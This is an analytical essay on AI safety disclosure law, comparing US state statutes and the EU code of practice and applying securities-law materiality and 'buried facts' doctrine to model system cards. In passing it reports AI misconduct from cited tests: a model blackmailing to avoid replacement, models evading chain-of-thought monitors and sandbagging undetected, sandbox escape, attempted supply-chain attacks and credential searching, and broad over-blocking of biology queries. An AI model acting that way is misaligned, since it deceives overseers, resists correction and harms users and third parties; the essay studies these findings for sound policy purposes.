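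The act also requires large frontier developers to get an annual independent audit, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the act that includes the rules on the framework, the transparency report and misleading statements. Within 30 days of getting the audit report, the developer must conspicuously publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

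Of the state laws, Illinois's comes closest to requiring separate disclosure. It requires a short summary to accompany a longer document and applies "conspicuously" to both. But the audit covers only whether the developer followed the rules. An auditor could certify full compliance for a company whose latest model was the most dangerous ever released, and the summary wouldn't have to mention the model's capabilities.

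### The EU's model report

The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers can meet these obligations by following the code of practice. They don't have to sign it, and as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, they can show compliance by other appropriate methods. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission is due to start enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

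Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must prepare a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. The required content goes well beyond the summaries in the state laws. It includes:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the testing methods, the scoring, and comparisons with human performance where these apply
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
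- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and the risks when testers draw out the model's full abilities
- available reports from independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows
- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

An EU report must explain what would change the developer's conclusion. This would be especially useful to someone judging a dangerous-capability finding, because they can check later whether the developer's reasons still hold. The state laws allow a developer to summarise an assessment and its result without that explanation.

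The full report, however, goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signatories have to publish a summary at most. A signatory must give the AI Office access to the full report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. It can do so through a public link or a secure channel, and it has obvious reasons to prefer the secure channel. If the AI Office agrees, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version that includes the justification for release.

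A regulator is less likely than a customer with ten minutes to miss a serious finding buried in a long report. The AI Office has a legal reason to read the whole report, and under the code it can request further samples from an evaluation, which a customer cannot. But the experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned that the Office's staff constantly have to meet urgent deadlines, and recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. The measures on the Model Report don't require developers to put the most serious finding first, so an overworked official could have to look for it in a document much like the one other readers get, but longer.

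| Law | Document | Audience | Required content | Rule on placement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Transparency report, which may be part of a system card | Public | Seven basic items; large developers add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Clear and conspicuous posting on the website; none inside the document | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
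| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | Public | Same | Same, though a new office may consider further publication requirements | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Transparency report; audit summary and redacted audit report | Public | Same, plus the results of a compliance audit | Same, but summaries must be machine-readable and the audit summary conspicuous | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |
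| EU AI Act, through the code of practice | Model Report | AI Office; the public gets at most a summary | Relevant test results with samples, external reports, and a justification for release | None in the measures on the Model Report | European Commission, from August 2026; information requests, access to models, recalls |

All three state laws also allow some redactions, for example to protect public safety, and have separate deadlines for reporting incidents to officials.

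### Complaints and enforcement so far

SB 53 drew its first prominent complaint within weeks of taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity risk, the first to receive that rating. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so breaking a voluntary promise made in one could now violate the law.

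OpenAI denied this. It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitutes and expert judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

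The complaint was about safeguards, but it also matters where OpenAI explained its framework. OpenAI had tried to clarify the framework in the safety report released with the model, so a customer who read only the framework would not have seen the interpretation that, according to OpenAI, made the release compliant. SB 53 requires a company that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version conspicuously within 30 days, with a justification. That rule applies only if OpenAI was changing its policy rather than explaining it, which is more or less what the two sides disagree about.

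The case also suggests that publishing documents can help even when they are hard to read. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promises with its release because OpenAI had published both. But an outside group can only complain, and when Nolan asked the California Attorney General's office about the matter, it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

New York and Illinois can't enforce their acts until 2027. Florida, meanwhile, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, accusing them of aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's conduct towards children is a large part of the case. The Florida Attorney General relied on common law and the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, so the lawsuit doesn't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic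 risk, and OpenAI has no system-card clause to invoke. These are still allegations, mainly about concealment, but a consumer-protection claim could cover findings that the frontier-AI laws leave out, such as regressions on self-harm.

### Federal action

President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these measures requires developers to publish test results. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it can't override the state laws.

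An act of Congress could pre-empt state AI laws. The California Legislature acknowledged this possibility in SB 53, which does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. New York and Illinois still went ahead with their own laws in 2026.

The states also allow federal rules to replace parts of their own. In California and New York, officials may let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting safety incidents, but developers must still publish a transparency report. Illinois goes further by letting a developer that follows a designated federal standard count as complying with the whole act, to the extent that it meets that standard. The federal standard must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and include incident reporting and independent audits, but it doesn't specifically have to include a public report. If Congress or a federal agency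 adopted a standard that required audits but not publication, a developer in Illinois could argue that it no longer had to publish a transparency report.

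## Deciding which findings need separate disclosure

A system card can contain hundreds of results, so a rule that requires developers to present some of them separately needs a criterion for choosing them. US courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades under securities law, which bars companies from misleading investors by leaving out "material" facts. The courts have had to decide how important a fact must be to count as material.

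### The securities-law test

The leading case is *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), which FindLaw reproduces. National Industries owned 34% of TSC, had five nominees on its ten-member board, and proposed to acquire all of TSC's assets in exchange for its own securities. In a joint statement recommending the deal to shareholders, the two companies reported that an investment bank thought the terms fair and had noted a substantial premium over the market price. They left out a later letter in which the bank valued some of National's securities at about $3.50 each, when the market price was $5.25. The appeal court calculated that the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%.

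The appeal court found this and other omissions material because a reasonable shareholder "might" consider such facts important. The Supreme Court thought that standard too low. It held that an omitted fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important when voting. The fact doesn't have to change anyone's vote, but a reasonable shareholder must be likely to see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

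The Court worried that managers who feared liability for every minor omission would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". AI developers could easily do the same if they had to feature everything a reader might find important, because the safest course would be to move much of the system card into the summary.

Under the "total mix" standard, a fact's importance also depends on what readers already know. TSC and National had prominently disclosed National's 34% stake in TSC and its five directors on TSC's board, so the Court would not say that shareholders obviously also needed to know that National's president chaired that board.

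In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger while its officers were discussing one with the eventual buyer. It argued that merger talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure, but the Court rejected that fixed rule. The Court said that probability should be judged by what the company did, such as passing board resolutions or instructing bankers.

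As a shortcut, accountants treated errors of less than 5% as immaterial. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepted this as a first step but not as a substitute for full analysis. A small error may be material if it masks a change in a trend, makes a loss look like a profit, or affects whether the company complies with regulations. A company also cannot excuse a material error by pointing to another that cancels it out.

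The bulletin gives the staff's views and is not a Commission rule. In the Federal Register version (1999), the staff also caution that it isn't definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts. But experts still thought it sound after 25 years, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024).

### Who the reasonable reader is

In the AI version of the test, someone reading about a model and deciding what to do takes the place of the shareholder deciding how to vote. The relevant mix of information is what the developer has already said prominently, in the launch post and executive summary. A finding needs separate disclosure if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable reader would see it as significantly altering that information. This goes further than the two cases did, because they concerned facts that companies had omitted or denied.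 A finding on page 200 of a model's documentation is already public, and courts have a separate doctrine for buried facts.

The Court in *Basic* also said that a company's wish to keep merger talks confidential might affect whether it had a duty to disclose them, but not whether they were material. Similarly, a developer should decide whether a finding is important before considering which details would help an attacker.

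The harder problem is that readers of a system card face different decisions, whereas the shareholders in TSC all faced the same vote. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what several groups need from developers' safety documents. Regulators check compliance with the law, and investors assess their exposure to AI risks. Deployers, the companies that build products on a model, want to know what operational or legal risks they may inherit. Members of the public mostly want to know what could happen to them.

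Recent findings show how far these interests diverge. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity and is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The table also includes the self-harm regressions from the Fable 5 card, with a judgement of how much each finding would matter to each reader.

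| Finding | Deployer | Member of the public | Regulator | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra reaches the Critical level | High: new checks may interrupt its product | High: attacks could hit services they rely on | High: stronger safeguards are due | High: affects sales and liability |
| Astra is harder to monitor | Depends on whether it relies on monitoring | Hard to act on | High | Low for now |
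| Fable 5 blocks almost all biology queries | Decisive for a biotechnology company | Low | Some, as evidence about safeguards | Depends on how many customers need biology |
| Worse answers on self-harm without Anthropic's system prompt | High: it must add its own protections | High for vulnerable users and their families | High where consumer law applies | Mainly a risk of lawsuits |

Deployers may care less about a capability than about the safeguards that come with it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's extra checks may pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no direct link to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but for deployers using OpenAI's API, the task stops.

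A developer that featured everything important to any of these readers would soon bury them in information, as the Court feared. For dangerous-capability findings, the best choice of reasonable reader is a member of the public. Deployers can look for operational changes in release notes, regulators can ask questions, and securities law protects investors. Someone who could die in an epidemic has no contract with the developer and can't opt out of the risk. The drawback is that one person can do little about most findings except vote, complain or support a campaign, though even that requires knowing about the risk.

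### A rare disaster against a common nuisance

*Basic* suggests an apparently neat rule of multiplying each finding's probability by its magnitude and disclosing everything above a cut-off. The following example applies the rule to two findings, using invented figures.

| | Finding A: the model could help a skilled team make a dangerous pathogen | Finding B: the model gives slightly worse advice on household bills |
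|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1-in-100,000 chance of one attack per year | 2 million people affected per year |
| Loss each time | $10 trillion | $60 |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $120 million |

With a cut-off of $110 million, the developer would have to feature the advice on bills but could leave the pathogen in the body of the card. If it raised its estimate of the chance of an attack to 1 in 90,000, the expected loss from the pathogen would rise to $111 million, and the developer would have to feature both.

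Nobody can estimate the chance of an attack that precisely. If experts put it anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is between $10 million and $10 billion, and the developer can't tell whether it exceeds the cut-off. Ten years without an attack would be almost no help in judging which estimate was right. The probability of that happening is 99.99% if the annual chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, and still 99.0% if the annual chance is a hundred times higher, at 1 in 1,000. By contrast, the developer could check its figures for household bills within weeks by sampling conversations.

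In practice, developers are much less precise than this. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, and none scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them.

Companies' judgements about particular models are also hard to verify. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's September card, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. But it notes that the judgement depends heavily on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed no outside check of that judgement. A numerical cut-off for separate disclosure would still rest on such opinions, and the company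 selling the model would set it.

The law doesn't require multiplying probability by magnitude. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* summarises the test that way, but the Court wrote of "balancing" the two. Even if the expected losses are equal, a reasonable reader may care much more about the pathogen than about the bills, because the pathogen's harm is irreversible and falls on people who never used the model.

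The Court's advice to look at conduct is more useful here. Outsiders can often see whether a developer delayed a release, added safeguards or called in the government, but they can't check its private estimate of the chance of an attack. A workable rule would rely on such events and on published statements wherever possible.

### Six possible triggers

The simplest trigger for separate disclosure is a model crossing a capability threshold. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra met its Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. Few people would dispute that such a finding belongs at the front of the document. This trigger is also easy to apply because the developer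 has already decided that the model meets the threshold.

But a developer writes its own thresholds, and this trigger gives it a reason to conclude that a model falls just short. SEC staff had a similar concern, and thought investors would want to know if managers were misstating earnings by amounts just under a percentage threshold. The trigger also misses harms for which the developer has no threshold, such as bad answers about self-harm. Disclosure could also quickly become routine. Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, so the same notice would appear with every release. Limiting the trigger to the first model that crosses each threshold would prevent this repetition.

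A developer could instead have to disclose when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had reached that conclusion about Astra the previous night. It also paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The public heard about the risk nearly four weeks before the release.

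Critics could object that "rule out" has no agreed meaning. If the evidence suggests a 5% probability that a model has a capability, one company may say it can't rule the capability out, while another would call the same evidence a clear pass. A weaker objection is that early disclosure alarms people about something that may turn out to be false. Defenders of the fixed rule in *Basic* made much the same argument about merger talks, and the Court rejected it, quoting a lower court's remark that it "assumes that investors are nitwits" who can't understand that mergers sometimes fall through.

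Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its novel-weapons threshold, but described that judgement as "much less clear". Requiring separate disclosure whenever a developer becomes less certain of a judgement would cover this near miss. It would not catch a developer that is confidently wrong, and outsiders can gauge confidence only from the developer's wording. The requirement could also lapse too soon. In the September card, Anthropic holds its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". If its confidence had stayed as low as it was for Mythos 5, a comparison of the two models would show no change and the finding would drop off the front page. The developer should keep reporting the uncertainty until it has good reason to be more confident.

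Regressions are easier to check, since anyone can compare two published scores. They also cover behaviour for which developers have no threshold, such as Astra's loss of monitorability. OpenAI watches for misconduct partly by having monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection. OpenAI stresses that the evidence comes largely from such tests, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall.

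An overall improvement shouldn't excuse a developer from reporting a regression. OpenAI ran Astra on 54,218 simulated coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, reports that the number of more serious flags for misbehaviour fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra. But flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more frequent. A reader who saw only the total would miss this increase. A low overall rating can also hide a regression. Anthropic rates the alignment risk of Claude Sonnet 5 as "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models.

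Noise can make a model look worse than its predecessor when it isn't. Suppose a developer runs 100 independent safety tests on a model that is no worse than its predecessor, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a decline. The developer should expect about five false regressions, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. Setting a minimum size for reportable declines would remove most of these. It should only be a first filter, however, since a small decline that continues over several models may matter more than a large one that doesn't recur. A trigger based on regressions would also miss growing capabilities, such as a model becoming much better at designing pathogens, because these count as improvements.

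An outside tester's disagreement is valuable because the developer doesn't control the result. OpenAI claims that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. Socket reports that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks against simulated open-source maintainers when AISI tested it. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Both results can be true because the tests were different, but a customer who reads only OpenAI's claim won't learn about the attempted attacks.

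Outside test results depend on the test settings as much as the developer's own results do. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet. Willison found this "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In its own account, AISI in effect replied that the behaviour deserved attention because it was "possible, sustained, and new". A separate disclosure should therefore state the settings beside the result. The trigger's biggest weakness is that it can't apply if nobody outside has tested the model, as seems to have happened with Mythos 5.1 and biological weapons. A developer could avoid disagreement by not inviting testers, so it should also have to say prominently when it had no outside testers.

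Finally, a rule could require developers to feature any safeguard that users can't see. This would have covered Fable 5's hidden limits on frontier AI development, but not the much broader block on biology queries, because users were notified when that block triggered. Some safeguards also need some secrecy to work. OpenAI disclosed that it trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, but its overview didn't explain how it picks them. This level of disclosure is a sensible minimum, because it tells honest users that their answers may differ but doesn't help attackers avoid being flagged.

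### A fixed list or a general standard

The Court in *Basic* would probably have objected to using any of the six triggers as a complete test. It held that treating any single fact as always decisive must include too much or too little, and that being easy to apply does not excuse this. Each trigger misses something serious, and most would sometimes require a developer to feature something trivial.

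But a general standard works in securities law partly because shareholders sue. Both cases began as shareholder suits, and companies have learned from decades of litigation what "material" means in practice. AI developers face few such cases, and shareholders and customers can't enforce the state publication laws themselves. If the rule only required developers to feature "material" findings, the developer would usually be the only judge of its own compliance. It could also argue for featuring good news, because reasonable readers do care about improvements. Five of the seven "most important things to know" in OpenAI's safety overview are about improvements or new protections.

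A fixed list is much easier to enforce because a journalist could check within an hour whether a developer had left a crossed threshold or a published lower score off the front page. A developer could still game the list by revising its thresholds or dropping a test it expected to do badly on, so a discontinued safety test should count as a regression unless the developer explains why it stopped.

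The best rule would combine the two, much as SEC staff treat 5% as the start of an analysis. The six triggers would set a minimum, so a developer that thought a triggered finding was trivial could say so in a sentence but could not leave it out. It would also have to feature any other finding that a reasonable member of the public would probably consider important. To judge importance, developers could use Musheno's definition in CSIS's guide to model evaluation, under which a capability is significantly dangerous if it expands who can cause a harm, or substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which they can do so.

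The general duty is needed because a list of triggers mostly reflects past problems. Hidden safeguards are an obvious trigger now, but few people drafting a list in May 2026 would have thought to include them.

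## How securities law treats material facts that are published but buried

The "buried facts" doctrine in US law applies when a company publishes a fact but hides it or splits it up so that a reasonable shareholder would miss its importance. A court can then find that the company misled shareholders. Courts seldom apply the doctrine, and they have often let companies put important facts in footnotes and exhibits. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules also specify where certain information must appear and how a company must write it. Anthropic had to follow those rules when it sold shares to the public in autumn 2026, so it has now described the dangers of its models in both system cards and a prospectus.

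### What counts as buried

The test that later courts quote comes from Judge Wald's opinion in *Kas v. Financial General Bankshares* (1986). Financial General, a bank holding company, asked one class of shareholders to accept $28 a share in a merger with a company that already controlled 95% of the votes. Two of Financial General's directors, Clark Clifford and Robert Altman, were also lawyers for the buyers and held posts in their companies. The appeal court thought shareholders would very probably care about this. But the company had disclosed most of the two men's roles on pages 14 to 16 and page 20 of the proxy statement, the document it sent shareholders before the vote. Only a few titles, such as Clifford's chairmanship of the buyer, were left to the annexes.

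The court asked whether there was "some conceivable danger" that a reasonable shareholder would fail to see what the scattered facts meant together. It found none, because the main text showed that both men were close to the buyers, and the missing titles added little.

The court also rejected the complaint that the company had fragmented the information by spreading it over three pages. The company had described its ten directors together in alphabetical order. Describing Clifford and Altman separately would have scattered the information about the others, and at least half the board had links to the buyers. Nor did the company have to use the words "conflict of interest", since any reasonable shareholder could see the potential conflict. AI developers could rarely rely on that last point, because most readers can't interpret a result such as a score of 0.56 on a virology test without an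 explanation.

Judge Rosenn applied the doctrine in *Werner v. Werner* (2001), which concerned a family-owned manufacturer of ladders. The company had created a plan to award shares to senior managers, and relatives outside management claimed that it had buried the plan in its documents. The company had described it in a letter to all shareholders, in a note to the annual report that came with the letter, and in one section of each of the next three annual reports. The court held that this was adequate. It contrasted the plan with three older cases in which the way a company disclosed something had disguised or seriously distorted it:

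- In *Kohn v. American Metal Climax* (1971), a company explained a merger in a 200-page statement. On page 2 it printed, in bold type, an adviser's opinion that the deal was fair. It left the directors' conflicts of interest and the advisers' lack of independence to appendices near the end.
- In *National Home Products v. Gray* (1976), a company split its account of a legal fight with its former president into three parts and put each in a different place.
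- In *Blanchette v. Providence & Worcester* (1977), a company told shareholders at the start of a prospectus that they would have "similar" voting rights after an exchange of shares. Information on the second-to-last page showed that the exchange would substantially dilute their votes.

Blanchette is the clearest of these. *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (Greco, 2017) explains that the company described its voting rules in the opening summary and the body, but mentioned only in a footnote to the accounts that those rules were no longer valid. The footnote was true, but it could not cure a misleading summary that shareholders were much more likely to read.

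Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has passages that resemble all three cases. Anthropic scattered the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage result over three widely separated pages, much like the legal fight in Gray. It also left that result out of the executive summary but featured outside testers' favourable results there, as the company in Kohn featured its adviser's good opinion. The hidden safeguard is most like Blanchette, because the card contradicted what the launch post had led readers to expect.

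Anthropic could still win in court. A judge would first have to find each fact material, and Anthropic could fairly cite the institute's own caveats about its test.

### No fixed line

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes between companies and their shareholders, borrowed the doctrine from the federal courts. Greco, a corporate lawyer, collects the court's decisions on the doctrine.

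| Case | Fact in dispute | Where it appeared | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weingarden v. Meenan Oil (1985) | Recent grants of stock options | Pages 30 and 31 of the proxy statement | Adequate |
| TCG Securities v. Southern Union (1990) | Pending litigation | A footnote in the proxy statement, and the body of an attached annual report | Adequate |
| Cinerama v. Technicolor (1991) | How many shares each director had committed to a related deal | An exhibit to a filing | Adequate |
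| Columbia Pipeline (March 2017) | A financial adviser's stake in the buyer | The adviser's own 319-page filing | Adequate |
| Vento v. Curry (March 2017) | An adviser's fees for financing the deal | Nowhere directly, though shareholders could try to work them out from two filings | Inadequate, and the court blocked the vote |

In TCG, the court held that no bright-line test can settle whether a company has buried a fact. The shareholder wanted a rule that material litigation can't go in a footnote. The court refused, partly because the company had also described the litigation in a report attached to the proxy statement and referred to that report throughout the statement. The footnote in Blanchette was different because it "radically changed" what that company had said in the main text.

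The two decisions of March 2017 came about two weeks apart and look contradictory. In Columbia Pipeline, disclosure in somebody else's 319-page filing was enough. In Vento, the company argued that shareholders could find the $14.025 million in financing fees in one document, learn roughly 100 pages into another that the adviser's affiliate was providing 40% of the debt, and multiply the two to get about $5.6 million. But the judge thought shareholders should reasonably expect to find an adviser's conflicts "in plain English in one place".

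Greco reconciles the two by looking at how important the fact was. The adviser in Columbia Pipeline owned more of its own client than of the buyer, so it had no material conflict to report. He also thinks it matters whether the fact is somewhere shareholders would naturally look. In Cinerama, for example, the judge thought anyone who wanted exact shareholdings would turn to the exhibits.

Under this approach, a page number alone would never show that an AI developer had buried a finding. A result on page 200 would probably be fine if it appeared in a chapter on biological weapons, and the summary referred to that chapter and gave a fair impression of the result. The same result might not be fine in a chapter on coding benchmarks.

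### How much work readers have to do

Some courts expect shareholders to do a lot of work themselves. In Werner, the company had not told shareholders how much its managers would gain from dropping a restriction on their shares before a sale. Even the Werner court held this omission immaterial, because shareholders could calculate the gain from old annual reports using a formula that Judge Rosenn set out.

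Federal judges have since made the point more bluntly. In *ProShares* (2013), a case about funds designed to deliver a multiple of an index's daily return, the Second Circuit wrote that a prospectus need not address investors "as if they were children in kindergarten". A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of Texas Dismisses Securities Claims For Purported Proxy Misstatements* (2016) describes how a Texas judge used that precedent in a dispute over a $474 million energy merger. Soon after the deal closed, the buyer cut and then suspended its cash payments to investors, who complained that the proxy statement had not warned them that the combined debt would breach a loan condition unless payments fell. The judge dismissed the case, partly because investors could have found the loan condition in the buyer's other filings, and he thought it was up to them to combine the available facts.

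The SEC has argued against the extreme version of this view. Investors in a Merrill Lynch technology fund sued because Merrill had not told them that it did investment banking for about a third of the companies in the fund. A trial judge dismissed the claim, ruling that the law does not require companies to disclose publicly available information. The proof that it was available was a spreadsheet the investors themselves had compiled from public filings. They later told the appeals court that compiling it had cost $7,000 in software services and taken 245 hours of professional work.

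In its June 2004 brief in that appeal, *Merritt v. Merrill Lynch*, the SEC argued that public availability can't be an absolute defence, and that the test is whether the information was reasonably available to shareholders. Companies were then filing more than 100,000 documents a year in the SEC's online database, averaging over 75 pages each, or at least 7.5 million pages a year. The SEC thought it no more reasonable to expect investors to know all of this than to expect them to know everything in the Library of Congress.

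The SEC relied heavily on a 1993 decision against International Paper. The company had given shareholders what the court called a "rather glowing description" of its environmental policies, without mentioning its record of breaking environmental rules. It argued that shareholders could have learned about the record from its annual filing and newspapers. The court rejected this argument because the company had never sent shareholders the filing, and the articles were few, narrow and old. Even information that a company sends to shareholders may not count as disclosed if it is "buried in unrelated discussions".

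A brief is only one side's argument and doesn't bind a court, but in this one the SEC mostly quoted the appeal court's own earlier decisions. The brief's reasoning fits AI documentation well. Under it, a developer could not defend a reassuring launch post merely by showing that a determined reader might have pieced together the full picture from a system card, two addenda and a risk report.

But the same reasoning sometimes helps the developer. The 1993 court accepted that shareholders may be assumed to know what the media have reported widely. By that standard, Fable 5's hidden safeguard soon became common knowledge.

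### Rules that fix placement in advance

The doctrine gives companies little guidance before they publish, and a shareholder has to sue to use it. The SEC's rules are more practical because a lawyer can check a draft against them. Three are especially relevant to system cards.

A prospectus is the document that offers securities to buyers. Rule 421(d) requires plain English on its front and back covers and in its summary and risk section. In these parts, the company must try to use short sentences, everyday words and the active voice, and to put complicated material in tables or bullet points. It must also try to avoid legal jargon, highly technical business terms and multiple negatives. Looser standards apply to the rest of the document, which makes sense because specialists need the technical detail. If the rule applied to system cards, Anthropic would have had to explain "CB-1" better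 in its executive summary.

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure rules for companies, governs the section on risk factors. The version the SEC adopted in 2020 requires a company to organise the risks under headings and give each its own sub-heading that adequately describes it. The company should avoid risks that could apply to any company, and must put any it includes at the end, under the caption "General Risk Factors". If the section runs to more than 15 pages, the company must also put a bulleted or numbered summary of the principal risks, no longer than two pages, near the front of the document.

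Under a rule like Item 105, OpenAI would have had to give the coding regression in the GPT-5.6 card its own heading instead of placing it under cybersecurity.

The last rule, in Item 10(e), covers "adjusted" profits, which make a company look better by leaving out certain costs. Companies may report these in their filings but must show the closest standard accounting figure with equal or greater prominence. SEC staff have objected, for instance, to companies that put the adjusted figure first or print it in bolder type.

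Anthropic's results show the difference this can make. Mowshowitz's review of the company's filing cites a Bloomberg report of an 11% adjusted operating margin for the third quarter of 2026, which would be a profit of nearly $1.9 billion on revenue of about $17 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter under standard accounting. An investor who saw only the adjusted figure would think the company was comfortably profitable.

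System cards contain similar pairs of numbers, such as Fable 5's scores on self-harm with Anthropic's system prompt (96%) and without it (58%). An equal-prominence rule would let Anthropic publish the 96% anywhere, as long as the 58% appeared beside it. This would probably be the easiest of the three rules to copy, because the developer has already treated the finding as important by featuring the better number, so nobody else has to decide whether it is.

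### Anthropic's prospectus as a test case

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages are risk factors. SpaceX had 38 pages out of more than 250. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. Anthropic's section would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute, over twice as long as the average system card.

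Much of that length comes from the law. In its Merritt brief, the SEC notes that a company's liability for a material misstatement in this kind of filing is "virtually absolute", even for an innocent mistake. SB 53, by contrast, exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that is strictly liable for omissions will include nearly everything. At 93 pages, the section was about six times the length at which Item 105 requires a summary, and each page of that summary has to cover roughly 46 pages of risks.

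Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards and oversight. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes passages on models that might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026) also lists much more ordinary risks, such as the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

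Item 105 doesn't require a company to separate findings about its own models from warnings about AI in general. A warning that AI could resist shutdown is not generic in the SEC's sense, because it wouldn't apply to a supermarket, for example. A company can therefore list that warning next to a finding about a particular model, even if the warning mentions no model.

Anthropic included some real events in its IPO filing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company described a Chinese state-sponsored group that manipulated its coding tool in September 2025 to attack about 30 targets. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that it also gave recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts on its own.

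In other places, though, Anthropic was vaguer than in its safety documents. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* describes the blackmail warning as being about advanced future systems, not Claude's current behaviour. But Anthropic had reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model often attempted blackmail in a fictional test in which it was about to be replaced. The two statements are compatible, since the test was contrived and the model is old. Still, an investor who read only the warning would have no reason to suspect that anyone had observed the behaviour.

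The same gap appears with theft. CBS News describes a warning that hackers, including state-sponsored ones, could gain access to Anthropic's models, finances and customer data. Anthropic had been more specific in the Fable 5 card, where it wrote that a hostile state might gain the unprotected model's biological capabilities. Investors mostly need to know that a theft would be expensive, but everyone else needs to know what the thief could do with the model.

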